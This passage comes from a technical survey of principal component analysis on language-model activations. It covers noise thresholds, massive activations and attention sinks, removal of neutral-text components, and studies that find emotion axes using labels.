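which is the variance in accounts of experience relative to the variance in encyclopedia articles. Stretching a direction multiplies both by the same factor, so this ratio does meet the objection. However, the result depends on the reference texts, and a direction with very little variance in either corpus can come first.

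Length normalisation limits the influence of unusually long activation vectors. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* scaled every activation to length one before centring, so the shares of variance it reports exclude differences in length. Scaling made sense there because the study analysed activations from all layers together, and later layers could otherwise have dominated.

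The effect of normalising varies greatly between models. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, PC1 accounts for 64% of the variance in the last layer's output but only 6% after the model's final normalisation, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Massive activations, which are very large values at a few tokens, can give PC1 such a large share of the variance. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that scaling to unit length barely changed the eigenvalues for CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions.

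Length normalisation also discards information. The passages (3, 0) and (1, 0) become identical, although the first is three times as far from the average. If a model represents mild and intense grief as shorter and longer steps in the same direction, normalising centred activations would merge them. Centring alone is the safest choice for the main analysis, with the other versions used as checks.

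### Computing the components for thousands of coordinates

If a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, their covariance matrix has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 134 megabytes however many passages there are, so one can process the activations in batches and discard each batch afterwards.

1. Start with a count $n$, a mean $m$ and a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix $M$, all zero.
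2. For the next batch, compute its count $n_B$, its mean $m_B$, and the sum $M_B$ of $(h-m_B)(h-m_B)^\top$ over its activations.
3. Let $\delta=m_B-m$, and combine the batch with the running totals:

$$M\leftarrow M+M_B+\frac{n\,n_B}{n+n_B}\,\delta\delta^\top,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\frac{n_B}{n+n_B}\,\delta,\qquad n\leftarrow n+n_B .$$

4. After the last batch, divide $M$ by $n$ to get $C$, and use a standard library routine to compute its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

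The term with $\delta\delta^\top$ accounts for the difference between the averages of the old and new batches. Dividing it by the total count gives the same $p(1-p)d^2$ that measured the effect of mixing two sources of text.

A simpler method averages the squares of the raw activations and then subtracts the square of the mean, but rounding errors can make the result badly wrong. If a coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1, the variance is the difference between 1,000,001 and 1,000,000. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold only about seven significant digits, so errors accumulated over thousands of passages can easily exceed that difference. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ran the model in 32-bit arithmetic but computed the covariance in 64-bit.

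The covariance matrix becomes impractically large when there are many more coordinates. Joining the activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would give 131,072 coordinates and a covariance matrix of 137 gigabytes. Researchers can instead apply the singular value decomposition (SVD) directly to the centred table of activations $X$. The SVD factors $X$ as $X=ULV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the principal components and the squared entries of the diagonal matrix $L$, divided by $n$, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

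A randomised SVD computes only the top $k$ components. It multiplies $X$ by slightly more than $k$ random vectors, which yields a small set of columns that mostly reflect the directions of greatest variance. It then finds perpendicular axes $Q$ for those columns, computes the much smaller matrix $Q^\top X$, and takes the SVD of that. This takes two passes over the data, according to *Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (2025). For a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the fastest version takes around $nd\log k$ operations, compared with $ndk$ for classical methods, according to *Finding structure with randomness* (2009). There is little need for this with 4,096 coordinates, because an ordinary computer can decompose the whole covariance matrix.

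### How large a component can arise by chance

PCA always returns a first component, even from data with no structure. The same text gives the same activations every time, so the noise here comes from which passages happen to be in the corpus, not from measurement error.

Imagine 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Every true eigenvalue is 1 and no direction is special. But in a sample of 10,000 independent passages, the largest eigenvalue will be about 2.7, because PCA searches through all directions for the one in which this particular sample is most spread out. For large samples, with $\gamma=d/n$, the eigenvalues of pure noise lie between

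$$(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.4096 and its square root is 0.64, so the eigenvalues range from 0.13 to 2.69. A plot of them would fall by a factor of about 21 from left to right, although the true variance is the same in every direction. Johnstone's formula in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue* implies that the largest eigenvalue varies by only about 0.01 from one sample to the next.

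Noise also tilts the components that are real. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, review what happens when one direction has a true variance $\ell$ and all others have a variance of 1. If $\ell$ is below $1+\sqrt\gamma$, the first component is practically at right angles to the true direction and contains no information about it. Above that threshold, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

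$$\cos^2\theta=\frac{1-\gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\ell-1)} .$$

The table applies these results to 4,096 coordinates. The last column is for a direction with twice the variance of the noise. The smallest sample is the size of Hippocorpus's set of recalled stories.

| Independent passages | Largest eigenvalue of pure noise | Smallest detectable true variance | Error in PC1 if the true variance is 2 |
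|---|---|---|---|
| 2,779 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 90° |
| 10,000 | 2.69 | 1.64 | 50° |
| 50,000 | 1.65 | 1.29 | 23° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 5° |

With 10,000 passages, a direction that has 100 times the variance of the noise would be off by only about 4°. Noise is therefore mostly a problem for the later components, but these may be the interesting ones if the first few are artefacts.

Small samples also inflate components' shares of variance. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that $K$ centred points span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Twenty passages therefore have at most 19 components, with an average share of at least 5.3%, regardless of their content. The study sensibly compares its results with those for random points.

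*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the noise range as a reference for activations and describes eigenvalues above it as signs of "structured, task-relevant directions". "Structured" is fair, but "task-relevant" claims too much, because a difference in punctuation could also produce an eigenvalue above the upper limit of that range. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) applies this limit to a model's weights more cautiously. It calls the limit a diagnostic, not proof that everything below it is noise, because trained weights are not random numbers. The same caution applies to activations, which are not random either.

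An untrained model is a more demanding comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ran the same articles through three copies of Pythia-160M with random weights. PC1 accounted for between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance, depending on the copy and layer, whereas an equal division among the model's 768 coordinates would give each 0.13%. Much of this structure must come from the text itself, perhaps because a few tokens are so common. In the trained model's token vectors, before the first layer, PC1 accounted for 5.02%, hardly more than with random weights.

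### Tests with shuffled data

Researchers can also estimate the noise level from their own data. The most popular method is parallel analysis, which *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes step by step. Researchers shuffle each column of the activation table separately, so that every coordinate keeps its values but the links between coordinates disappear. They then run PCA on the shuffled table, and do this 19 times in total. They keep PC1 if its eigenvalue exceeds all 19 of the shuffled first eigenvalues. They then compare PC2 with the shuffled second eigenvalues, and continue in the same way until a component fails. If there were no real components, PC1 would pass by chance about one time in 20.

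*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that this works for sufficiently large components under certain conditions, one of which is that each component involves more than a few coordinates. Massive activations can create components that consist of a single enormous coordinate. Shuffling a column doesn't change its variance, so such a component is just as large in the shuffled data and fails the test.

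A giant component can also hide smaller and more interesting ones by raising the apparent noise level, so that they fail the test. Dobriban and Owen describe this effect, called shadowing, and their remedy is to subtract the giant component from the data and test the remainder. This can keep too many components, as they believe most versions of their method did on a set of human genetic data.

Shuffling can also mislead when some rows are noisier than others, as when short passages give noisier averages, because shuffling a column spreads that noise over all the rows. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, show an example with one real component in which the shuffling test finds eleven. They propose leaving every number in place and flipping its sign at random. This keeps the size of each entry, so noisy rows stay noisy, but removes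 the pattern across rows and columns. On the same example, their test correctly finds one component.

Components of a language model's activations can pass these tests easily. A pass shows only that the coordinates are not independent of each other, which is already expected. Hundreds of components may well pass, so the tests are more useful for ruling out components than for selecting those worth interpreting.

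### Split-half agreement and the problem of counting tokens

A more direct test is to split the passages randomly into two halves, run PCA on each, and measure the cosine of the angle between the two versions of a component. The cosine is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even moderate agreement is very unlikely to be chance.

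Agreement between the two halves understates the accuracy of the full analysis. For a direction with twice the variance of the noise and a corpus of 50,000 passages, the table above gives an error of 23°, which is a cosine of 0.92 with the true direction. Each half has only 25,000 passages and so a larger error, and the two errors are independent. The cosine between the two halves' estimates would therefore be only about 0.72. Requiring a cosine of 0.9 between the halves would reject a component that the full corpus had located fairly well.

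High agreement can also arise because both halves contain the same mix of sources. If PC1 separates blogs from interviews, it will do so in both halves. Splitting the text by source or by author is a harder test.

The data must be split by passage, not by token. Tokens from one passage share its language, subject and author, so if tokens were split at random, the halves would agree partly because they contain the same passages. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats each position in each sequence as a separate data point. This is fine for describing a set of activations, but the number of positions is misleading as a sample size for the same reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used 65,705 activations from only 88 articles, so the sample size is 88 for anything that stays constant within an article, such as its subject.

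The noise threshold depends heavily on how many samples are counted as independent. In a corpus of 50,000 passages with 300 tokens each, treating all 15 million tokens as independent puts the largest noise eigenvalue at 1.03, while counting only the passages puts it at 1.65. The right figure for an analysis of tokens lies somewhere between, depending on how much of the variation is constant within a passage. Burns and colleagues handle a similar problem well. They based their margin of error on 3,800 independent examples, because their roughly 180,000 test results came from repeating those examples with different prompts or models. Hong and colleagues note that the sign-flipping test can be adapted to data with dependent blocks. For activations, one could flip a coordinate's sign for all the tokens of a passage together.

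### Tied components and arbitrary signs

Two components with nearly equal eigenvalues can be unstable even when both are well above the noise. If $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\lambda$, a direction at angle $\theta$ in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ has the variance

$$\lambda\cos^2\theta+\lambda\sin^2\theta=\lambda ,$$

which doesn't depend on $\theta$. Every direction in the plane is equally good, and any two at right angles could serve as PC1 and PC2. The data fix the plane but not the axes within it.

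Eigenvalues from real data are never exactly equal, but a small gap has almost the same effect as equality. Consider two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 3.05 and 3, where PC1 should lie along the first. With 10,000 passages, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about 0.03 between them, and this error turns PC1 by 25°. In the example with eigenvalues of 6 and 1, the same error turns PC1 by only 0.2°.

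The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this general. As *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, the error in a component grows in proportion to the error in the matrix and in inverse proportion to the gap between eigenvalues. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle $\theta_k$ between the true component $k$ and the one computed from a sample satisfies

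$$\sin\theta_k\le\frac{2\,\lVert\hat C-C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{k-1}-\lambda_k,\;\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})},$$

where $C$ is the true covariance matrix, $\hat C$ is the one computed from the sample, and $\lVert\hat C-C\rVert$ is the largest error in the variance along any direction. For PC1, only the gap to $\lambda_2$ counts.

When several eigenvalues are close, researchers should therefore compare the spaces that their components span. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) uses the term subspace consistency for this case, where the sample may locate the space correctly even though the individual components can't be distinguished. To measure the agreement, researchers can put these components from one half of the corpus into the columns of a matrix $V$ and those from the other half into $\hat V$. The singular values of $V^\top\hat V$ are the cosines of the principal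 angles between the two spaces, as *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) defines them. If all the singular values are close to 1, the spaces match closely, even if no individual components do.

Components with nearly equal variance can also swap order. PC1 tracked valence at one layer of Gemma-4-E4B but not at the next, possibly because valence had moved to PC2. Looking at the first few components together would show whether it had.

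Rotating the axes within a tied space can make them more readable, for example by making each involve as few coordinates as possible. The total variance stays the same, but Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the rotated axes can look quite different if one more component is included. A language model's coordinates may be arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect axes chosen this way to have a clearer meaning.

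The sign of a component is arbitrary too. If $v$ is an eigenvector then so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue, and different programs may return either one. In Jolliffe and Cadima's plot of the fossil teeth, the large teeth happen to be on the left. Researchers should ignore the sign of the cosine when they compare components across halves, layers or models. They can then choose a sign by convention, such as the one that gives a chosen passage a positive projection, so that "the positive pole" refers to the same end throughout.

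## Large directions that say nothing about content

In many language models, the first principal component (PC1) of the activations explains a large share of the variance and is easy to reproduce, but it is almost unrelated to what the text means. It mostly separates a few tokens, such as the first one in each passage, from all the others. Researchers have to account for this component before they can find the main directions in text about human experience. More ordinary differences, such as position, language and topic, can easily dominate the next few components.

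### Where massive activations come from

In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an older open model from Meta, a typical entry in an activation has a size of about 0.2. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence were hundreds or thousands of times larger. The largest was about 2,600. They called these entries massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number rather than the whole list. All four were in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depended on the text. Across 100 long passages, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

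Massive activations occur on different tokens in different models. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only on the first token, but in Mixtral-8x7B, they can also occur on punctuation and words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations are closely tied to attention. Each layer has many attention heads. At each token, a head compares the token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The weights must add up to 1 even when the head has no useful information to move between tokens. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

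Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed calculation to it in every text. This pushes its activation towards a particular trigger direction. More than 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can do so later in a text, because early heads put most of their weight on the token itself.
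2. An early MLP multiplies the square of the projection onto the trigger direction by a large factor, and writes the result into a few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B this happens in layer 2.
3. The large values stay in the residual stream, because the middle layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
4. The normalisation before each attention step leaves little except the few large coordinates, so all these tokens end up with nearly the same key. Many heads have queries that match this key, and the tokens become sinks.
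5. Near the end, one or a few late layers write values of the opposite sign, which cancel the large ones. In LLaMA2-7B this is layer 31 of 32.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes them to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, and reports that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer, but in some models they build up in stages. The disagreement matters little for PCA, because the size of the values affects it whatever their trigger.

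When Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero in layer 2, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the activations to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model evidently depends on these activations but gets almost no information about the text from them.

Attention sinks can also exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but barely changed the share of heads with sinks (46.0% and 44.7%). The model also predicted text slightly better. A model with an unfamiliar design may therefore not have the problem, so it is worth checking first.

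### How a few tokens take over PC1

The formula for mixing two groups of texts, $p(1-p)d^2$, also applies to tokens. Suppose that one token in 100 has a value of 2,600 in some coordinate and the others are near zero there. The variance of that coordinate is about $0.01\times0.99\times2{,}600^2\approx67{,}000$. If the other 4,095 coordinates each had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a high estimate for LLaMA2-7B, their variances would add up to only about 1,000. PC1 would then account for more than 98% of the total variance, mostly because of those few tokens.

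Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, prove a similar result for activations that have not been centred. To test the cause in LLaMA3-8B, they deleted the first layer's MLP output at the start marker, a special token that the software puts before the text. With that output deleted, neither the dominant direction nor the attention sinks formed.

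In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured PC1 in the middle layers of ten models. It accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, with the Gemma-2 models at the low end and Qwen-2.5-7B at the top. In Pythia-160M, its share starts at 5% in the token vectors, much as in the untrained copies described earlier, and rises to 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 4. Training therefore creates the dominant direction. The final normalisation reduces its share to 6%.

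The share also depends on passage length, because a longer passage still has only one first token. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, it was 88% for passages of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. Two studies of the same layer could report very different values for PC1 just because they split the text into passages of different lengths.

PC1 contains almost no information about content in these models. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on activations averaged over each text's first 64 tokens, for four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model. Using PC1 alone, average accuracy was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activations never changed the average by more than 0.2 percentage points.

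Yet removing PC1 while the model is running makes its predictions much worse. When Delisle and Tan replaced every projection on PC1 with the overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, whereas the same change to a random direction had no visible effect. When they used the average for each token position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama-3.1-8B apparently depends on its first token differing from the rest along PC1, and on little else from that direction. A direction can therefore be essential to a model without carrying any information about what the text says.

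### What happens to the other components

If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, a direction with a share $s$ of everything else has a reported share of only

$$(1-w_1)\,s.$$

When $w_1=99.9\%$, a direction that accounts for a fifth of the remaining variance has a reported share of only 0.02%. A reader could easily dismiss it as noise, although it may be the most important difference between the texts. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, PC2 has a reported share of 0.74%, which is 11% of the variance outside PC1.

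Summaries of fit are misleading for the same reason. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The dominant direction also makes the most important features unstable between training runs. Likewise, a finding that the first ten components explain 99% of the variance may reflect little more than the model's attention sinks.

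PC1 is much larger than any other component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next 64 components together account for only about 31% of the variance that remains after PC1 is removed. The main directions of content are therefore probably modest in size, and no single axis is likely to explain most of human experience.

### Dropping tokens, removing PC1 or normalising

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. The table shows PC1's share with and without the first token, as measured by Delisle and Tan on passages of up to 128 tokens. For the last column, they also left out special tokens, such as the start marker, wherever they occurred.

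| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

This works very well for GPT-2 and Llama with its usual start marker, and discards almost nothing. In Pythia and Qwen, enough later tokens have large values that PC1 remains. The same happens in Llama without the start marker, so it is better to keep the marker when running the model and drop its activation afterwards. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks in some models that differ from the one at the start marker, which is another reason not to rely on position alone.

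Dropping activations by length is more reliable. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan discarded every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result. But at layer 30, where the outliers were smaller, a cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left PC1's share at 75%, while cutoffs of 5 and 10 reduced it to 8%. The cutoff therefore needs checking at each layer.

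Dropping these tokens could discard some content. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models summarise sentiment at punctuation and names. A full stop may therefore contain useful information about the sentence before it, so dropping all punctuation would be a mistake. Dropping only the tokens with massive activations probably loses little, because normalisation makes them nearly identical to each other before later layers process them.

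Removing PC1 keeps every token and discards one dimension out of thousands. It has little effect on the classifiers but loses some information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations predicted 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token was with PC1 included, and only 19% without it. Much of that difference may come from the first position, where the next token is especially hard to guess. Removing PC1 is also sufficient only if the large values lie along one direction. If the affected tokens differ in other ways, those differences remain and can produce a misleading PC2.

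Normalising each token's activation to length one gives every token the same influence, but loses the information about intensity described earlier. It has to be done before averaging, because a single value of 2,600 in a passage of 250 tokens adds 10.4 to the passage's average, about 50 times the typical size of an entry. PC1 would then sort passages by how many such tokens they contain, and scaling the averages afterwards would not undo this. Averaging from the 50th token onward, as in the recording protocol above, excludes a large value at the first token but not one at a later full stop.

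The best choice for the main analysis is to run the model on the complete text, drop activations with unusually large norms, and average the rest. This removes the known problem and changes little else. Removing PC1 and normalising are useful checks.

### Position, language, genre and topic

Activations still encode more than meaning after the massive activations are removed. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 in eight models and tested how well the remaining activations predict other properties of a token. The activations predicted 68% to 95% of the variation in the token's position (on a logarithmic scale) and 92% to 94% of the variation in how common it is. Information about both properties is therefore still there for PCA to find, but these figures combine all the remaining directions, so they don't show that either property is a leading component.

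Labelled methods have trouble with such properties too. Hollowell rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. On ordinary documents, at least 52% of the vectors had their highest projection at a token that could not name a concept. Even when the document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The surrounding passages were often emotionally relevant, so these peaks don't discredit the vectors. But the top token alone is a poor guide to what a direction represents, whether that direction is an emotion vector or a principal component.

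Unwanted differences call for different treatment depending on how closely they are tied to experience:

- **Position and length** depend on how researchers cut the text. They can subtract the average activation at each position and use passages of equal length, which loses little of interest.
- **Formatting**, such as headings and repeated line breaks, is best cleaned up before the model reads the text. However, a writer's line breaks and capital letters may be part of how they express distress.
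- **Language** can dominate a multilingual corpus. Running PCA on each language separately keeps all the differences within a language, and one can then check whether similar axes appear in each.
- **Genre** is harder. Subtracting each source's average removes the difference between diaries and blogs, but if the diaries are sadder, it removes that as well.
- **Topic** is often part of the experience. Accounts of funerals contain more grief than accounts of football, and a direction that separates these topics will overlap with one for grief.

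Removing a direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it. If the cosine between the topic direction and the grief direction is 0.6, removing the topic direction also removes $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the squared length of the grief direction. PCA provides no way to identify which part of the overlap is due to topic, so it is usually better to leave topic in and compare the components with the recorded topics afterwards.

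### Removing the components of neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues dealt with many unwanted differences at once. They ran Claude on emotionally neutral text, applied PCA to the activations, and kept enough components to cover 50% of that text's variance. If these components are $u_1,\dots,u_k$, the cleaned version of an emotion vector $v$ is

$$v'=v-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j^\top v)\,u_j .$$

The same formula could clean the activations of an unlabelled corpus before PCA. The idea is that whatever varies in neutral text, such as grammar and subject matter, can't be emotion.

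The number of components the 50% rule removes depends on how the variance in the neutral text is distributed. If massive activations give PC1 97% of that variance, the rule removes only PC1 and leaves variation from grammar and subject matter in place. Without massive activations, it may remove dozens of components. Removing half the variance of the neutral text can also remove a different share of the emotion vectors' variance. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the step removed 18% of it.

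"Neutral" also means different things in different studies. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write conversations between a person and an AI assistant on programming, facts and practical tasks, with "NO emotional content whatsoever" and no pleasantries. Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal behaviour, used 250. Khan and colleagues took 12,810 Reddit comments that people had labelled neutral. Technical conversations, stories and Reddit comments differ in many ways even when they all lack emotion, so the directions removed will depend on which set a study uses.

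The evidence that cleaning helps is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that it improved emotion recognition and brought their valence direction closer to a separately trained sentiment direction, but did not consistently help classifiers tell positive text from negative. They warn that it may discard relevant information. In *Reading Between The Lines*, the cleaned vectors ranked the correct emotion 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. Because this comparison is with chance rather than with the original vectors, it shows that the cleaned vectors work but not that cleaning improved them.

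Choosing neutral texts also means dividing texts into emotional and unemotional ones, so the method is no longer free of emotion labels. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues were already using 171 emotion labels, so one more label made little difference, and they report that their main findings also hold without the cleaning step.

For an unlabelled analysis, the objection is much more serious, because the choice of neutral text can decide which component comes first. For example, a corpus might have a variance of 10 along a topic direction, 4 along valence and 3 along urgency, all at right angles, so that PC1 is topic. If the neutral text is technical conversations that vary in topic and urgency but not in valence, removing its main components makes valence PC1. If it is product reviews, which vary in topic and valence but seldom in urgency, PC1 becomes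 urgency instead, even though the corpus and the model are the same.

If valence comes first after the components of neutral text are removed, that would be weak evidence that valence is the model's main axis, because the procedure spares emotion but can remove competing directions. Neutral text such as technical conversations can still differ in whether a problem has a solution or whether an action can be undone. Peiris proposed these situational features as an alternative to emotion, and removing the components of technical text might delete them before anyone could test them.

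A reference text chosen without regard to emotion would weaken the objection, though no reference text is neutral in every respect. Researchers could, for example, shuffle the words within each passage of their own corpus, run the model on the shuffled text, and remove the main components of the resulting activations. This would target differences that don't depend on word order, such as language and vocabulary. But it would also remove much of the information about topic and some about emotion, because a shuffled account of a funeral still contains the word "funeral".

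It is safer to run the main analysis without neutral-text removal. Researchers can use the separate records to identify components that follow source, language or topic, and leave those components in the results. They can then apply neutral-text removal in a second analysis and publish the reference text. If a component appears only in the second analysis, they should describe it as a difference between the corpus and that particular reference text.

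## What has been found as labels are removed

Choosing neutral texts is only one way to bring human categories into an analysis that is meant to do without them. Researchers can introduce categories at five points:

1. They can group texts by label and run PCA on the average activation of each group.
2. They can have texts written to express a particular emotion or role.
3. They can select texts on a theme, such as wellbeing.
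4. They can put an instruction before each text, such as a request to name its emotion.
5. They can compare the finished directions with labels, to score or name them.

Scoring the directions against labels cannot change them, although researchers sometimes use the scores to decide which layer, model or prompt to report. The other four uses of labels can affect which direction comes first. Studies therefore differ in how much they rely on labels, and most of those that found an emotional axis used labels in at least one of these four ways.

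### Averages for each emotion

Grouping texts by label has the strongest effect, because averaging within each group removes most of the differences unrelated to the label before PCA is run. Suppose a set of texts has a variance of 100 along a topic direction and 4 along valence, and a text's label determines its valence but is unrelated to its topic. PCA on the individual texts would put topic first. Averaging over $n$ independent texts per label leaves the variance along valence unchanged but cuts the variance along topic to $100/n$. With 50 texts per label, the variance along topic is 2, so valence comes first.

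Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations across 1,200 stories for each emotion and used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the averages can differ very little in topic. Among their 171 emotion vectors, PC1 accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. The correlations with human ratings, 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, were calculated using the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of people. At some layers, arousal was spread over PC2 and PC3.

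The percentages are shares of the variance among 171 averages. The same two directions could account for a much smaller share of the variance among individual texts. Even among the averages, other components account for 59% of the variance, so valence and arousal are far from a complete description of the emotion vectors.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used only nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. Each category had about 50 short paragraphs. Radwan recorded the activation at each paragraph's final token, averaged the activations within each category to get its centroid, and took PC1 of the nine centroids. Radwan called the resulting direction a "label-free" valence axis.

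Radwan then tested this direction on sentences from film reviews. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a random positive sentence had a higher projection than a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 83%.

The term "label-free" is too generous, though. Nobody marked a text as positive or negative, but four of the nine categories are pleasant, four are unpleasant and one is neutral. By the formula $p(1-p)d^2$, a difference between two groups contributes most to the variance, for a given $d$, when the groups are the same size. The list of categories therefore favours valence over, say, the difference between anger and everything else. Radwan also counts the nine names and nine writing prompts as 18 "supervision events", which is a fairer description.

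Still, a balanced list doesn't guarantee that valence comes first. Radwan applied the same steps to electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 123 people who had watched emotional videos in the same nine categories. PC1 of the recordings resembled arousal, with joy and fear at the same end, and was almost useless for telling pleasant videos from unpleasant ones. Radwan had to use valence labels to find a valence axis.

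Two more results show how much the method depends on its settings. When Radwan used the nine emotion words themselves instead of paragraphs, the direction did no better than guessing on the film reviews, and doing better took roughly 20 paragraphs per emotion. In another model, Qwen3-8B, the direction scored 79% at the best of five layers but no better than chance at a layer halfway through the model. Without labelled reviews to compare the layers, someone could easily have picked one where the method fails.

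### Texts rewritten to vary in emotion

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used a collection of neutral sentences that had versions in several emotions. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, subtracted the overall mean and computed the principal components, without first averaging by emotion. The labels affected only the writing, but this was enough to favour emotion, because the researchers chose the collection so that emotion would be the main systematic difference between the texts.

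They interpreted each component by the order of the averages for nine emotions along it (counting neutral as one). The table gives their interpretations for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Component | One end | Other end | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| PC2 | happy, surprise | fear, sadness | dominance, or sense of control |
| PC3 | excitement, happy, envy | anger, fear | approach or avoidance |
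| PC4 | happy, neutral | surprise, fear | arousal |

Happiness is at one end of all four components and fear is at the other. The four names therefore depend on where a few other emotions fall, and some of those placements fit the names poorly. Many psychologists class anger as an approach emotion, because angry people tend to move towards whatever angered them, yet anger falls at the avoidance end of PC3. Reichman and colleagues acknowledge that the matches are inexact and that many components mix several emotional signals.

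The order of the emotions along each of the first three components is quite stable from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. But any direction puts the averages for the nine emotions in some order, even a direction that mostly separates topics. To show that a component represents emotion, one would also need to know how much of the variance along it is between emotions and how much is between sentences with the same emotion.

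The same team then compared the rewritten sentences with eight collections of text written by people, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they measured the cosine between its average activations in the two kinds of text. The mean cosine was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the text was in English, so the emotional directions are not just a product of the rewriting. However, the comparison relied on the emotion labels that come with all eight collections, so it doesn't show that emotion would be the leading difference within any of them.

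### Clusters found without labels, but with a prompt

Iyer and colleagues used k-means to cluster the Reddit comments from GoEmotions without the emotion labels. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. With two clusters, the result usually resembles a split along PC1, the direction in which the points vary most.

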